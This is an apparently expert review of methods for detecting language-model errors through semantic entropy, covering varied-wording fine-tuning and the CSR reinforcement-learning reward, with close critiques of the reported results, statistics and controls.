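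Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this hurts error detection. They drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's low-temperature answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.52 for self-consistent errors. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones.

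Newer models have the problem too. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, all the sampled answers fell into a single group on 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong. The 99% figure probably overstates the repetition, because it comes from made-up financial texts with easily confused names, and the similarity threshold used for grouping may have merged different answers. On that benchmark, a score that uses degrees of similarity instead of groups had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.49 for ordinary semantic entropy.

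Reasoning seems to make models repeat the same wrong answer more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points.

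### Standard fine-tuning narrows a model's output

Fine-tuning on single answers may reduce variety, which would be another reason to change the training data. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example responses. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and phrases between a model's responses to the same prompt, so a higher score means less variety. The average Self-BLEU across the six models rose from 13.9 to 23.4 on short stories and from 16.1 to 43.6 on short instructions. The quality of the writing also improved.

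The one exception in twelve comparisons was Qwen-3-8B on short stories, where Self-BLEU fell slightly. That model had already been post-trained and kept producing step-by-step reasoning, which made its earlier responses unusually repetitive.

Klypa and Cherednichenko blame two things: the model ignores rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. They address both by changing the loss and leaving the data alone. In ordinary training, the push on the target token's score is proportional to 1 minus its probability. Their loss first sharpens the probabilities, as a temperature below 1 would. With two candidate tokens at 0.9 and 0.1 and a temperature of 0.5, the target's probability counts as 0.988, so the push shrinks from 0.1 to 0.012 and the alternative keeps more of its probability. The loss also gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts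 poorly, using the factor

$$g(p, \gamma) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the target token before sharpening. With $\gamma = 2$, this is about 1.0 for a token at 0.3 but only 0.03 for a token at 0.9. Average Self-BLEU was 12.0 on the stories and 20.9 on the instructions, close to the values before fine-tuning, and accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests was about the same as after standard SFT.

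These are mostly writing tasks, where many different responses are good. On a factual question, varied wording is useful only if it helps indicate whether the answer is right, and it may not. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice datasets. In all nine comparisons, the tuned model's explanations for an answer were more alike and the ECE of its answer probabilities was higher. But a larger loss of variety didn't always come with a larger rise in ECE. Mistral's explanations lost the most variety on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where its ECE rose by only 1.8 points. On MMLU they lost slightly less, but its ECE rose by 21.1 points. Another measure of variety, the share of distinct word pairs, went up in some comparisons and down in others.

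### How the varied training works

Li and colleagues build the data for varied SFT in three steps:

1. Start from the reference answer and ask a language model for a new answer with the same meaning in different words. Show it all the earlier versions each time, and raise the temperature gradually from 0.7 to 1.1.
2. Give the complete set to a language model acting as judge, which decides whether all the answers agree. If it finds any inconsistency, discard the whole set.
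3. Turn each remaining wording into a separate training example.

The second step is strict. If each of nine wordings had a 5% chance of changing the meaning, this step would discard 37% of the sets. It may also favor questions whose answers are easy to rephrase, since there are few ways to reword a date or a name.

With $K$ wordings $y_1, \dots, y_K$ of the answer to question $x$, training maximizes

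$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \pi(y_k \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability. The best solution for a single question gives each wording a probability of $1/K$. With nine wordings, the entropy of the strings would then be 3.17 bits, but semantic entropy would be 0 if the grouping recognized them all as equivalent.

In the DPO version, the preferred response is a list of varied wordings joined into one text, and the rejected response is a list of near-copies of the reference answer. Training makes the varied list more probable relative to the repetitive one. At test time, however, the model gives one answer per sample, and each sample is drawn independently. It isn't obvious why this training should affect separate samples, because a model could learn to write perfectly varied lists while still starting every list with the same answer.

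The DPO training is also very light. It uses at most 1,000 pairs in one pass, or about 250 weight updates, at one-fiftieth of the SFT learning rate. The SFT runs use up to 10,000 examples for four epochs, or about 5,000 updates. Both train LoRA adapters. A third variant applies varied SFT and then DPO.

### Two examples

Two SQuAD questions show the intended effect. Before training, the model gave the same answer all nine times to each question, so semantic entropy was 0 for both. It correctly answered "Water" when asked what can be electrolyzed to produce oxygen and hydrogen, and incorrectly answered "Orange" when asked about the color of the Broncos' uniforms in Super Bowl 50.

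After training, all nine answers to the first question still mention water, as in "Water electrolyzed" and "Distilled water electrolysis for oxygen and hydrogen production". The answers about the Broncos include deep blue, black and gold, silver and white, and crimson and gold. Grouped by color scheme, they form three groups of two and three groups of one, with an entropy of 2.50 bits.

The grouping of the right answers depends on how strict the entailment test is. "Distilled water" implies "water" but not the reverse, so a strict two-way test could separate them. If it also put "Water solution" and "Water molecules" in their own groups, the split would be 4-3-1-1 and the entropy 1.75 bits. The wrong answer would still have the higher score, but by much less than if all the water answers formed one group.

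None of the nine new answers about the Broncos is orange. If the original model had been uncertain between orange and some other color, we would expect orange to appear in at least a few samples. The training may have taught the model to change the content of a short answer along with its wording, because an answer like "Orange" is hard to reword without changing its content.

### Results on three datasets

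The main experiment uses instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy comes from nine samples at a temperature of 0.8. These are its AUROCs:

| Model and dataset | No further training | Standard SFT | Varied SFT | Varied DPO | Varied SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.761 | 0.772 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.708 | 0.749 | 0.710 | 0.698 | 0.755 |
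| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.657 | 0.660 | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| LLaMA3, TriviaQA | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.810 |
| LLaMA3, SQuAD | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.759 | 0.749 |
| LLaMA3, NQ-Open | 0.676 | 0.745 | 0.711 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.839 |
| Qwen2.5, SQuAD | 0.692 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.715 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5, NQ-Open | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.739 |

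The varied versions beat standard SFT in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the combination of SFT and DPO beat it in all nine of its comparisons. The combination was the best of the three varied versions in four cases, though Li and colleagues describe its results as generally between those of the two separate methods.

They also set a threshold that 80% of right answers pass and counted the errors that pass with them. On NQ-Open, varied SFT lowered this figure from 33.7% to 19.0%, and on SQuAD the figure fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. They describe the figures as shares of the wrong answers, which is hard to reconcile with the AUROCs. If higher entropy always makes an error more likely, passing 80% of right answers and only 19% of wrong ones requires an AUROC of at least (0.80 + 0.81)/2, or 0.805, but the paper's highest AUROC on NQ-Open is 0.775. The figures may instead be shares of all questions. With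 about 70% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that pass on NQ-Open would then have fallen from roughly 48% to 27%.

Accuracy changed most on TriviaQA:

| Model | No further training | Standard SFT | Varied SFT | Varied DPO | Varied SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 66.3% | 62.0% | 62.8% | 69.0% | 61.5% |
| LLaMA3 | 69.3% | 55.5% | 60.8% | 69.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 58.8% | 48.0% | 51.8% | 58.8% | 52.8% |

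Varied SFT lowered the models' accuracy by 3.5 to 8.5 points here, although Li and colleagues call accuracy "generally stable". DPO did not lower it. On SQuAD and NQ-Open, all the varied versions stayed within 3 points of the original models.

All three original models answer only 27% of SQuAD questions correctly. Models that can read the passage usually get more than 90% right, so the original three probably had to answer from memory. Some of the variation in their answers may come from questions that are unclear without the passage.

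### How much of the gain comes from varied wording

The average gain over standard SFT was 0.012 for varied SFT, 0.010 for DPO and 0.025 for the combination. The three datasets each have between 3,610 and 17,900 validation questions, but the accuracies suggest that the models were tested on only 400 of them. With that few questions, a gain has to be at least about 0.05 to be statistically significant, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results. None of the 24 gains is that large, and six are below 0.01.

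The combination beat standard SFT in all nine comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single gain. If it were no better than standard SFT and the comparisons were independent, this would happen only once in 512 times. The comparisons probably aren't independent, because the three models likely answered the same questions. The combination is also the best of three variants, which makes nine wins by chance more likely. The paper gives one result per setting, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

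The baselines vary between experiments. For Qwen2.5 without further training, the AUROC of semantic entropy on NQ-Open is 0.715 in the main results, 0.699 in a comparison of decoding methods and 0.629 in a comparison with other detectors. Different settings may explain the variation. Varied SFT scored 0.740, so its gain could be 0.025, 0.041 or 0.111, depending on the baseline.

Standard SFT, which uses no varied wording, raised AUROC by 0.024 on average over the original models. The three varied versions raised it by 0.040, so more than half of that improvement came with standard SFT. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with one reference answer per question in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*. They fine-tuned three models on the same three datasets and used GPT-5-mini to mark the answers. For a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose by 0.046 on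 NQ-Open and 0.049 on TriviaQA, averaged over three LoRA-style methods.

Hu and colleagues link better detection to less variation in answer length, which is nearly the opposite of the argument for varied training. The two can both hold, because AUROC improves when right answers become more uniform in meaning and also when wrong answers vary more in meaning. However, Hu and colleagues' evidence for the link is a correlation. They tried to shorten answers by putting examples in the prompt, but this neither reduced the variation in length nor improved detection, so they couldn't tell whether one causes the other.

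The models Hu's team trained also became 2.6 to 6.1 points more accurate on TriviaQA, whereas standard SFT lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 points in the study by Li's team. Hu's team trained for one epoch at a fifth of the learning rate Li's team used. Li's team may have trained its standard SFT models too aggressively, which would make them a weak control.

The limit of 10,000 training examples could also mean that standard SFT trained on more new information than varied SFT. If the limit counts each wording separately, standard SFT could cover 10,000 questions and varied SFT only about 1,100. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 8,000 facts already known to the models and 8,000 new ones. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the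 new ones. It did not fall this way when the training set contained only known facts. Fewer new facts could therefore explain why varied SFT lost less accuracy on TriviaQA than standard SFT did.

Repeating each reference answer in the control would remove this difference. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which rewords questions instead of answers, includes a similar control. The control repeats the original questions until it has as many training rows as the reworded set.

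Raising the sampling temperature also adds variety and takes much less compute than fine-tuning, but the best varied version beat the original model in all 18 comparisons at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. Some of that advantage comes from picking the best of three versions, and the results also fluctuate a lot. On SQuAD, the best varied version of Qwen2.5 had an AUROC of 0.748 at a temperature of 0.8, 0.810 at 1.0 and 0.700 at 1.2 with twelve samples.

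Li and colleagues also tried two other decoding methods. Nucleus sampling picks only from the most likely tokens, in this case those that together make up 95% of the probability. Diverse beam search builds several answers in parallel and penalizes similarity between them.

| Method | Qwen2.5, NQ-Open | Mistral, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary sampling | 0.699 | 0.653 |
| Original model, nucleus sampling | 0.727 | 0.739 |
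| Original model, strongly diverse beam search | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Best varied version | 0.774 | 0.765 |

The better decoding method achieved nearly half of the gain for Qwen2.5 and about three quarters of it for Mistral. Nucleus sampling removes unlikely tokens, so it reduces variety at a given temperature. Its success with Mistral suggests that removing stray answers can help as much as adding new ones.

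### Testing the signal on the original models' answers

The next experiment was meant to show that varied training produces a general signal of error. Li and colleagues took the original models' answers, marked them as right or wrong, and tested how well the tuned models' semantic entropy predicted those marks. The AUROCs ranged from 0.616 to 0.768, which they describe as consistent transfer. But the original models' own entropy predicts the same marks without any training, and it often does so better:

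| Model | Source of the entropy | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Original model | 0.745 | 0.708 | 0.657 |
| Mistral | Tuned model | 0.637 | 0.616 | 0.710 |
| LLaMA3 | Original model | 0.778 | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| LLaMA3 | Tuned model | 0.703 | 0.665 | 0.668 |
| Qwen2.5 | Original model | 0.732 | 0.692 | 0.715 |
| Qwen2.5 | Tuned model | 0.744 | 0.718 | 0.768 |

The tuned model did better in only four of nine cases, three of them with Qwen2.5, and was worse by 0.020 on average. The baselines in this study can shift by several hundredths between experiments, so the small differences mean little, but Mistral's drops of 0.108 and 0.092 are hard to attribute to such shifts.

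This result is weak evidence for a general signal. It shows that the same questions tend to be difficult for a tuned model and its original, which is unsurprising because they share nearly all their weights. The experiment also does not test transfer between architectures, because each tuned model is used to assess only its own original. A better test would check whether adding the tuned model's entropy score to the original's improves the prediction.

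On TriviaQA, AUROC for Mistral and LLaMA3 rises on the tuned model's own answers and falls on the original model's answers, which looks like what happens when a model forgets facts. Varied SFT also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, which fits this explanation. But forgetting can't explain all of this, because standard SFT lowered LLaMA3's accuracy even more without raising its AUROC, and DPO raised LLaMA3's AUROC from 0.778 to 0.816 without lowering accuracy.

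### Why wrong answers might scatter more than right ones

The training data does not show which of the model's own answers are wrong. Every example is a wording of a reference answer, and the loss encourages the same variety on every question. If wrong answers vary more than correct ones, the extra variation must therefore come from a difference that was already in the model or from something it learned indirectly.

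One possibility is that a model is slightly uncertain even when all nine of its samples are identical. A model that gives an answer a probability of 0.97 will repeat it in all nine samples 76% of the time, and a model that gives it 0.9999 will do so nearly always. Training that flattens the probabilities would make these two cases easier to tell apart. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) provides some evidence of such uncertainty. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples detected errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities achieved AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73, respectively.

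If this were the whole explanation, raising the temperature should work about as well as fine-tuning, and it doesn't seem to. The explanation also doesn't fit the Broncos example well, because the original answer disappeared from the samples altogether.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) suggest another possibility in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When a model can't link a training question to anything it knows, it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions tend to have. They propose that the model then falls back on this "blind guess" when it is asked an unfamiliar question after training.

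They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA with different labels for the unfamiliar questions. When those questions were labeled "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to random questions instead, the model gave that answer equally often regardless of familiarity.

Varied SFT trains the model on nine wordings of the answer to each unfamiliar question. When the model guesses blindly, it could then produce an unusual phrase of roughly the right type, such as a color scheme, and its samples could have little in common. On familiar questions, its knowledge would keep the main word the same across samples while the rest of the sentence changed. This fits both SQuAD examples, but standard SFT also pairs unfamiliar questions with many different answers, so its blind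 guesses should be fairly scattered too. The idea also applies less naturally to DPO, which trains on whole lists.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would first sort the training questions into known and unknown, as Kaplan's team did by checking whether the model answered correctly under several different prompts. They would then train four models on the same questions with the same number of updates:

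| Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|
| One wording, repeated | One wording, repeated |
| Nine wordings | One wording, repeated |
| One wording, repeated | Nine wordings |
| Nine wordings | Nine wordings |

If blind guesses cause the scatter, varying the answer wording only for unknown questions should produce most of the effect. If the model learns a general habit of rewording, varying it only for known questions should be enough. Training another pair of models on known questions alone would show whether any gain remains when there are no new facts to cause forgetting. Such training might worsen calibration, because Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on known questions made models overconfident.

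To test for hidden doubt, researchers could take questions that the original model answered the same way in every sample and record the exact probability it gave each answer. If training mostly brings out existing doubt, the questions whose answers vary after training should be those where the original answer had a slightly lower probability. Researchers should report right and wrong answers separately and have people check how the answers were grouped, since treating "Distilled water" and "Water" as different answers can raise entropy when there is no real disagreement.

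### Calibration remains unmeasured

AUROC and the share of missed errors both measure discrimination. Li and colleagues don't report whether any confidence score matches accuracy, but they could calculate this from their existing samples by treating each question's largest group as the answer and that group's share of the samples as the confidence. In the Broncos example, confidence would fall from 1 to 0.22, which is an improvement because the answer is wrong. In the electrolysis example, where the answer is right, confidence would stay at 1 if the grouping puts all the water answers together, but would fall to 0.44, which is too low, if the grouping is strict.

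Varied SFT could improve or worsen calibration overall. The original models got about 70% of their answers wrong on SQuAD and NQ-Open, so if they were overconfident there, a general rise in entropy would probably bring confidence closer to accuracy. The same rise could make the models underconfident on TriviaQA, where they were right more often. A fair test would compare varied SFT with the original model after fitting its temperature, because fitting the temperature also spreads out the answers and needs no new training data.

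The study uses reference answers both to produce all the varied wordings and to mark the test answers. The training and test questions are different, so a mistake in one reference answer doesn't directly affect both training and marking. But the references in a dataset have features in common, such as how much detail they give and which year's facts they reflect. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce these features, which then makes its test answers more likely to be marked right.

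Varied SFT can also change the wording of correct answers in ways that may cause them to be marked wrong. After training, the low-temperature answer to the electrolysis question was "Water electrolyte pair". This names the right substance, but the two-stage marking rule could count it as wrong because it isn't an exact match for "Water" and "Water" doesn't entail it. If the samples for this question also have high entropy, the AUROC would count this as an error detected by semantic entropy, even though the model only worded its answer oddly.

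## Training wrong answers to disagree

Fine-tuning on varied wordings encourages variety on every question, whether or not the model's answer is right. Yu and colleagues' method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), instead uses reinforcement learning to reward right answers for agreeing with each other and wrong answers for disagreeing. If it works, answers that all agree will usually be right, and answers that vary widely will usually be wrong.

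### The reward for one group of answers

For each training question, the model samples $K$ answers. A judge (GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model) compares each answer with the reference answer and with every other answer in the group. Let $Q_j$ be 1 if answer $j$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat{p}_j$ be the share of the other $K-1$ answers that match it. The calibration reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is

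$$r_j = Q_j\,\hat{p}_j + (1 - Q_j)(1 - \hat{p}_j).$$

A right answer earns the share of the others that match it, and a wrong answer earns the share that don't. Suppose a group has eight answers, of which three are right and five are wrong:

| The five wrong answers | Each right answer earns | Each wrong answer earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 2/7 | 3/7 | 0.375 |
| Four the same, one different | 2/7 | 4/7 for the four, 1 for the other | 0.518 |
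| All different | 2/7 | 1 | 0.732 |

If $a$ is the share of right answers in the group, and $\bar{p}_R$ and $\bar{p}_W$ are the average match rates of the right and wrong answers, the group average splits into two parts:

$$\bar{r} = a\,\bar{p}_R + (1 - a)(1 - \bar{p}_W).$$

The second part dominates when few answers are right, and it rises when the wrong answers differ from one another, while the first part dominates when nearly all answers are right and rises when answers agree. Neither part rewards the model for replacing a wrong answer with a right one.

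Within a mixed group, every wrong answer earns a higher calibration reward than every right one, as in all three rows of the table. If $k$ of the $K$ answers are right, a right answer can match at most $k-1$ others, so it earns at most $(k-1)/(K-1)$. A wrong answer can match at most $K-k-1$ others, so it earns at least $k/(K-1)$.

CSR corrects this by adding a correctness reward, for a total reward of $Q_j + \lambda r_j$. With $\lambda = 1$, each right answer in the example receives 1.29, more than any wrong answer can receive.

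The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, along an S-shaped curve. It starts below 1 so that a lone right answer earns more than the wrong ones. If one answer is right and the other seven are all wrong in different ways, the right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns $\lambda$. At 1.2, even two right answers earn less than wrong ones that all differ, because each right answer earns 1.17. The schedule relies on such groups having become rare by then, but the models still get fewer than a third of HotpotQA questions right at the end of training.

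### How the reward changes the model

The training algorithm, GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely. When the five wrong answers are all the same or all different, the group contains only two reward values, and the results are +1.29 for right answers and −0.77 for wrong ones, the same as with a correctness reward alone.

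CSR makes a difference when some wrong answers match and others don't. In the middle row of the table, with $\lambda = 1$, the results are +1.18 for each right answer, −0.96 for each of the four matching wrong answers and +0.32 for the wrong answer that doesn't match. Training therefore makes that answer more likely, even though it is wrong.

CSR also learns from groups with no right answers, where a correctness reward gives no training signal because every answer scores 0. It shifts probability from common wrong answers to rare ones. But if all eight answers are the same wrong answer, they all score 0 under CSR too, and the model learns nothing from them. CSR can then reduce that error only if a later group includes a different answer, or if training on other questions changes how the model answers this one.

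The reward doesn't aim for confidence that equals accuracy. Suppose the model's leading answer has a probability $p$ of being right, and the model gives it a share $q$ of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, its expected reward is

$$p(1 + q) + (1 - p)(1 - q) = 1 + q(2p - 1).$$

If $p$ is above 0.5, repeating the answer more often always increases the reward, so the best policy is to give it every time, even if it is right only 70% of the time. Repetition lowers the reward when $p$ is below 0.5, and the best policy is then to give many different answers. A correctness reward alone favors repetition in both cases. CSR should therefore help most on questions the model will probably get wrong, and could leave it overconfident on the rest. This calculation ignores the small penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training stops well before the optimum.

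### Results on four datasets

Yu's team trained instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. They tested each model on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions and 1,000 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. The models answered from memory. The team sampled 16 answers to each test question at a temperature of 0.7 and used $e^{-\text{entropy}}$ as the confidence score.

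The comparison includes two methods that train a model to state its confidence. Rewarding Doubt scores the stated number with a logarithmic rule, while RLCR combines a correctness reward with a Brier penalty. Both need only one answer per question. The table gives ECE and then AUROC, averaged over the four datasets:

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.173, 0.747 | 0.259, 0.788 | 0.201, 0.743 |
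| Correctness only | 0.186, 0.767 | 0.258, 0.782 | 0.206, 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197, 0.777 | 0.122, 0.760 | 0.133, 0.802 |
| RLCR | 0.163, 0.702 | 0.199, 0.703 | 0.184, 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108, 0.834 | 0.111, 0.868 | 0.130, 0.805 |

CSR reduced average ECE by 35% to 57% compared with the original models, and raised AUROC for all three models. Correctness-only training changed both measures much less. However, CSR improved accuracy less than correctness-only training did. Llama answered 18.8% of HotpotQA questions correctly before training, 30.8% after correctness-only training and 27.0% after CSR. On the other three datasets, accuracy barely changed under either method.

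The practical gain is smaller than the change in ECE suggests. If a system refuses the questions it is least confident about, CSR raises its average accuracy over all refusal rates, compared with correctness-only training, from 0.622 to 0.636 with Llama, from 0.507 to 0.555 with Qwen, and from 0.599 to 0.639 with Mistral. A question counts as right if at least half of its sampled answers are right.

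Each result comes from a single training run, and the paper reports no error bars. The large improvements over the original models are unlikely to be sampling error, but for Mistral, CSR's lead of 0.003 over Rewarding Doubt on both measures could easily be.

### Where stated confidence does better

A stated-confidence method beat CSR in five of the 24 comparisons on individual datasets:

| Model and dataset | Measure | Stated-confidence method | CSR |
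|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MS MARCO | ECE | Rewarding Doubt, 0.101 | 0.156 |
| Mistral, MS MARCO | ECE | Rewarding Doubt, 0.188 | 0.251 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | ECE | RLCR, 0.061 | 0.075 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | AUROC | Rewarding Doubt, 0.907 | 0.871 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | AUROC | Rewarding Doubt, 0.790 | 0.761 |

Refusals may explain the two AUROC results. After training with Rewarding Doubt, Mistral declined to answer 34.5% of HotpotQA questions and 27.6% of NQ-Open questions, and the study counts every refusal as a wrong answer. A refusal with a stated confidence of 0 is easy to separate from correct answers, so it raises AUROC without showing that the model states lower confidence when it gives a wrong answer.

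CSR discourages refusals. If all eight samples are "I don't know", they match each other and count as wrong, so they earn nothing, while eight different guesses each earn $\lambda$. After training, refusals fell from 12.6% to 0.1% of Llama's HotpotQA responses. Someone who reads a single answer therefore gets a guess where the original model might have said it didn't know, and doesn't see the disagreement that 16 samples would show.

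RLCR may look worse than it is because Yu's team kept its original training prompt, which includes supporting passages, but tested the model without passages. In a separate experiment with Qwen, they gave passages to every method and tested on HotpotQA and two similar datasets. RLCR's average ECE was 0.101, close to CSR's 0.085. Correctness-only training improved calibration here, lowering average ECE from the original model's 0.141 to 0.094, and its AUROC was 0.780, against 0.789 for CSR. On one of the three datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Rewarding Doubt had the best ECE and AUROC. Most of CSR's advantage over correctness-only training therefore seems to come from questions a model must answer from memory.

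### Which parts of the method matter

Training Llama with the calibration reward alone cut its HotpotQA accuracy from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 examples, as the calculation for mixed groups would predict. With so few right answers left, its AUROC varied between 0.84 and 0.99. Training with the correctness reward alone ended with an AUROC of 0.81, and training with both rewards reached 0.91.

Raising the weight during training matters much less. For Qwen on HotpotQA, the final ECE was 0.115 with the S-shaped schedule, 0.118 with a constant weight of 1 and 0.125 with a linear increase. These differences are small enough to be normal variation between training runs. The size of the weight matters more for some models. With Qwen3-14B, the usual range lowered accuracy, so the team used weights from 0.5 to 0.7, and average ECE still fell from 0.273 to 0.149.

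CSR also needs fewer samples at test time. With CSR, Llama's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.90 to 0.91 with 8, 16 or 32 samples, while the original model's rose from 0.69 with 8 to 0.74 with 32.

The judge compares every pair of answers, which takes 28 judgments per question in training and 120 in testing. Replacing the judge with a threshold on word overlap changed average ECE by less than 0.01 but lowered AUROC by 0.023 to 0.062. The drops were largest for Qwen and Mistral on MS MARCO, where answers are often full sentences.

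### Evidence of doubt, or a trained habit?

The reward uses the reference answer, so the model doesn't have to detect its own errors during training. On a new question there is no reference answer, so wrong answers can disagree with each other more than right ones do only if something in the question or in the model's internal state is associated with error. The test results show that the model learned such an association, which could be as simple as recognizing which types of HotpotQA question tend to be hard.

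Results on the other datasets help rule that out. Averaged over the three models, CSR reduced ECE by 64% on HotpotQA and 31% on the other datasets, and raised AUROC by 17% and 8%, respectively. About half the improvement therefore carried over. But all four datasets consist of factual questions, and the same judge marks the answers in training and testing.

Training and evaluation also use closely related signals, because the reward depends on how often sampled answers match and semantic entropy depends on the same matches. To see whether the gains were specific to semantic entropy, the team applied four other scores to the same samples. CSR did better than both the original models and correctness-only training in 23 of 24 comparisons of average ECE and AUROC. Three of these scores use word overlap instead of the judge, so the gains don't come from a quirk of the judge's groupings. But all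 four rely on agreement among samples, which CSR trains.

The one exception comes from a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, which the team fitted to labelled answers separately for each model. With this score, the original Llama had an average ECE of 0.029 and the CSR version 0.031. Labelled data can therefore remove most of the miscalibration without changing the model. CSR still raised AUROC from 0.750 to 0.792, so its better ranking of questions is harder to get by refitting the score.

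A fitted sampling temperature would have been another useful control. Lamb and colleagues fitted one for a similar Qwen model and roughly halved its calibration error on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. CSR lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.188 to 0.086 on TriviaQA and from 0.249 to 0.087 on NQ-Open. The two studies use different confidence scores, but a temperature change may achieve much of CSR's effect on calibration. CSR seems to improve discrimination more than a temperature change does. It raised AUROC by 0.08 on TriviaQA and 0.06 on NQ-Open, compared with about 0.02 on each dataset in the temperature study.

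Some of that gain in AUROC may come from how the study labels questions. If seven of 16 samples give the right answer and the other nine all give different wrong answers, the most common answer is right, but the study counts the question as wrong. Scattered wrong answers therefore raise the entropy and can also cause the question to be labelled wrong, which makes entropy look like a better predictor of errors. Grading a separate low-temperature answer would avoid this.

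One example suggests that CSR amplifies uncertainty the model already had. When asked who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric, the original Llama named the comedian George Carlin in 10 of 16 samples, with a confidence of 0.35. The reference answer is Justice Harlan. After correctness-only training, the model named Carlin all 16 times, with a confidence of 1. After CSR, its answers formed 11 groups, with a confidence of 0.11, but none of them was Harlan.

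The evidence is consistent with a trained habit that uses real information about likely errors. Yu and colleagues don't claim that CSR improves a model's stated confidence or its decisions about when to refuse. Testing P(True) before and after training would show whether the information is available outside the sampling pattern. Using the trained model's entropy to predict the original model's errors would show whether that entropy ranks the same answers better.

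Faulty reference answers are a particular risk with this method. If a model consistently gives a correct answer that the reference list lacks, CSR penalizes that consistency and trains the model to vary its answer. A test whose reference list lacks the same answer would then count the resulting uncertainty as a success.

### Diversity under other definitions of calibration

Other work also connects diversity with calibration, but often uses "calibration" in a different sense. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) changes preference training so that models give a wider range of responses. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies whether generated text is as unpredictable as it should be. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose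 and colleagues, 2026) trains models to sample from distributions named in the prompt.

Hu and colleagues label these differences in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. Semantic calibration compares confidence with correctness, distributional calibration compares outputs with the range of valid responses, and probabilistic calibration compares samples with a requested distribution.

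| Work | What is measured | What it should match | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Confidence from semantic entropy | Share of samples that are right | Semantic |
| Slocum and colleagues, theory | Probability of each response | Share of people who prefer it | Distributional |
| Slocum and colleagues, experiments | Probability of an option's letter | Whether the option is right | Semantic |
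| Cao and colleagues | Entropy of generated text | Loss on human text | Distributional |
| Baldelli and colleagues | Frequency of each output | Distribution named in the prompt | Probabilistic |

**Preference training.** Slocum's team points out that the penalty in RLHF and DPO for moving away from the starting model combines two things: it favors responses that the starting model finds likely, and it favors variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety its own weight $\alpha$ and keeps $\beta$ for closeness to the starting model. If a share $p$ of people prefer a response, its best probability is

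$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Ordinary DPO is the case $\alpha = \beta$. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B and the starting model finds them equally likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's best solution gives A 99.9999% of the time. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers this to 99.9%, and raising it to 1 gives 80%, the same as the share of people.

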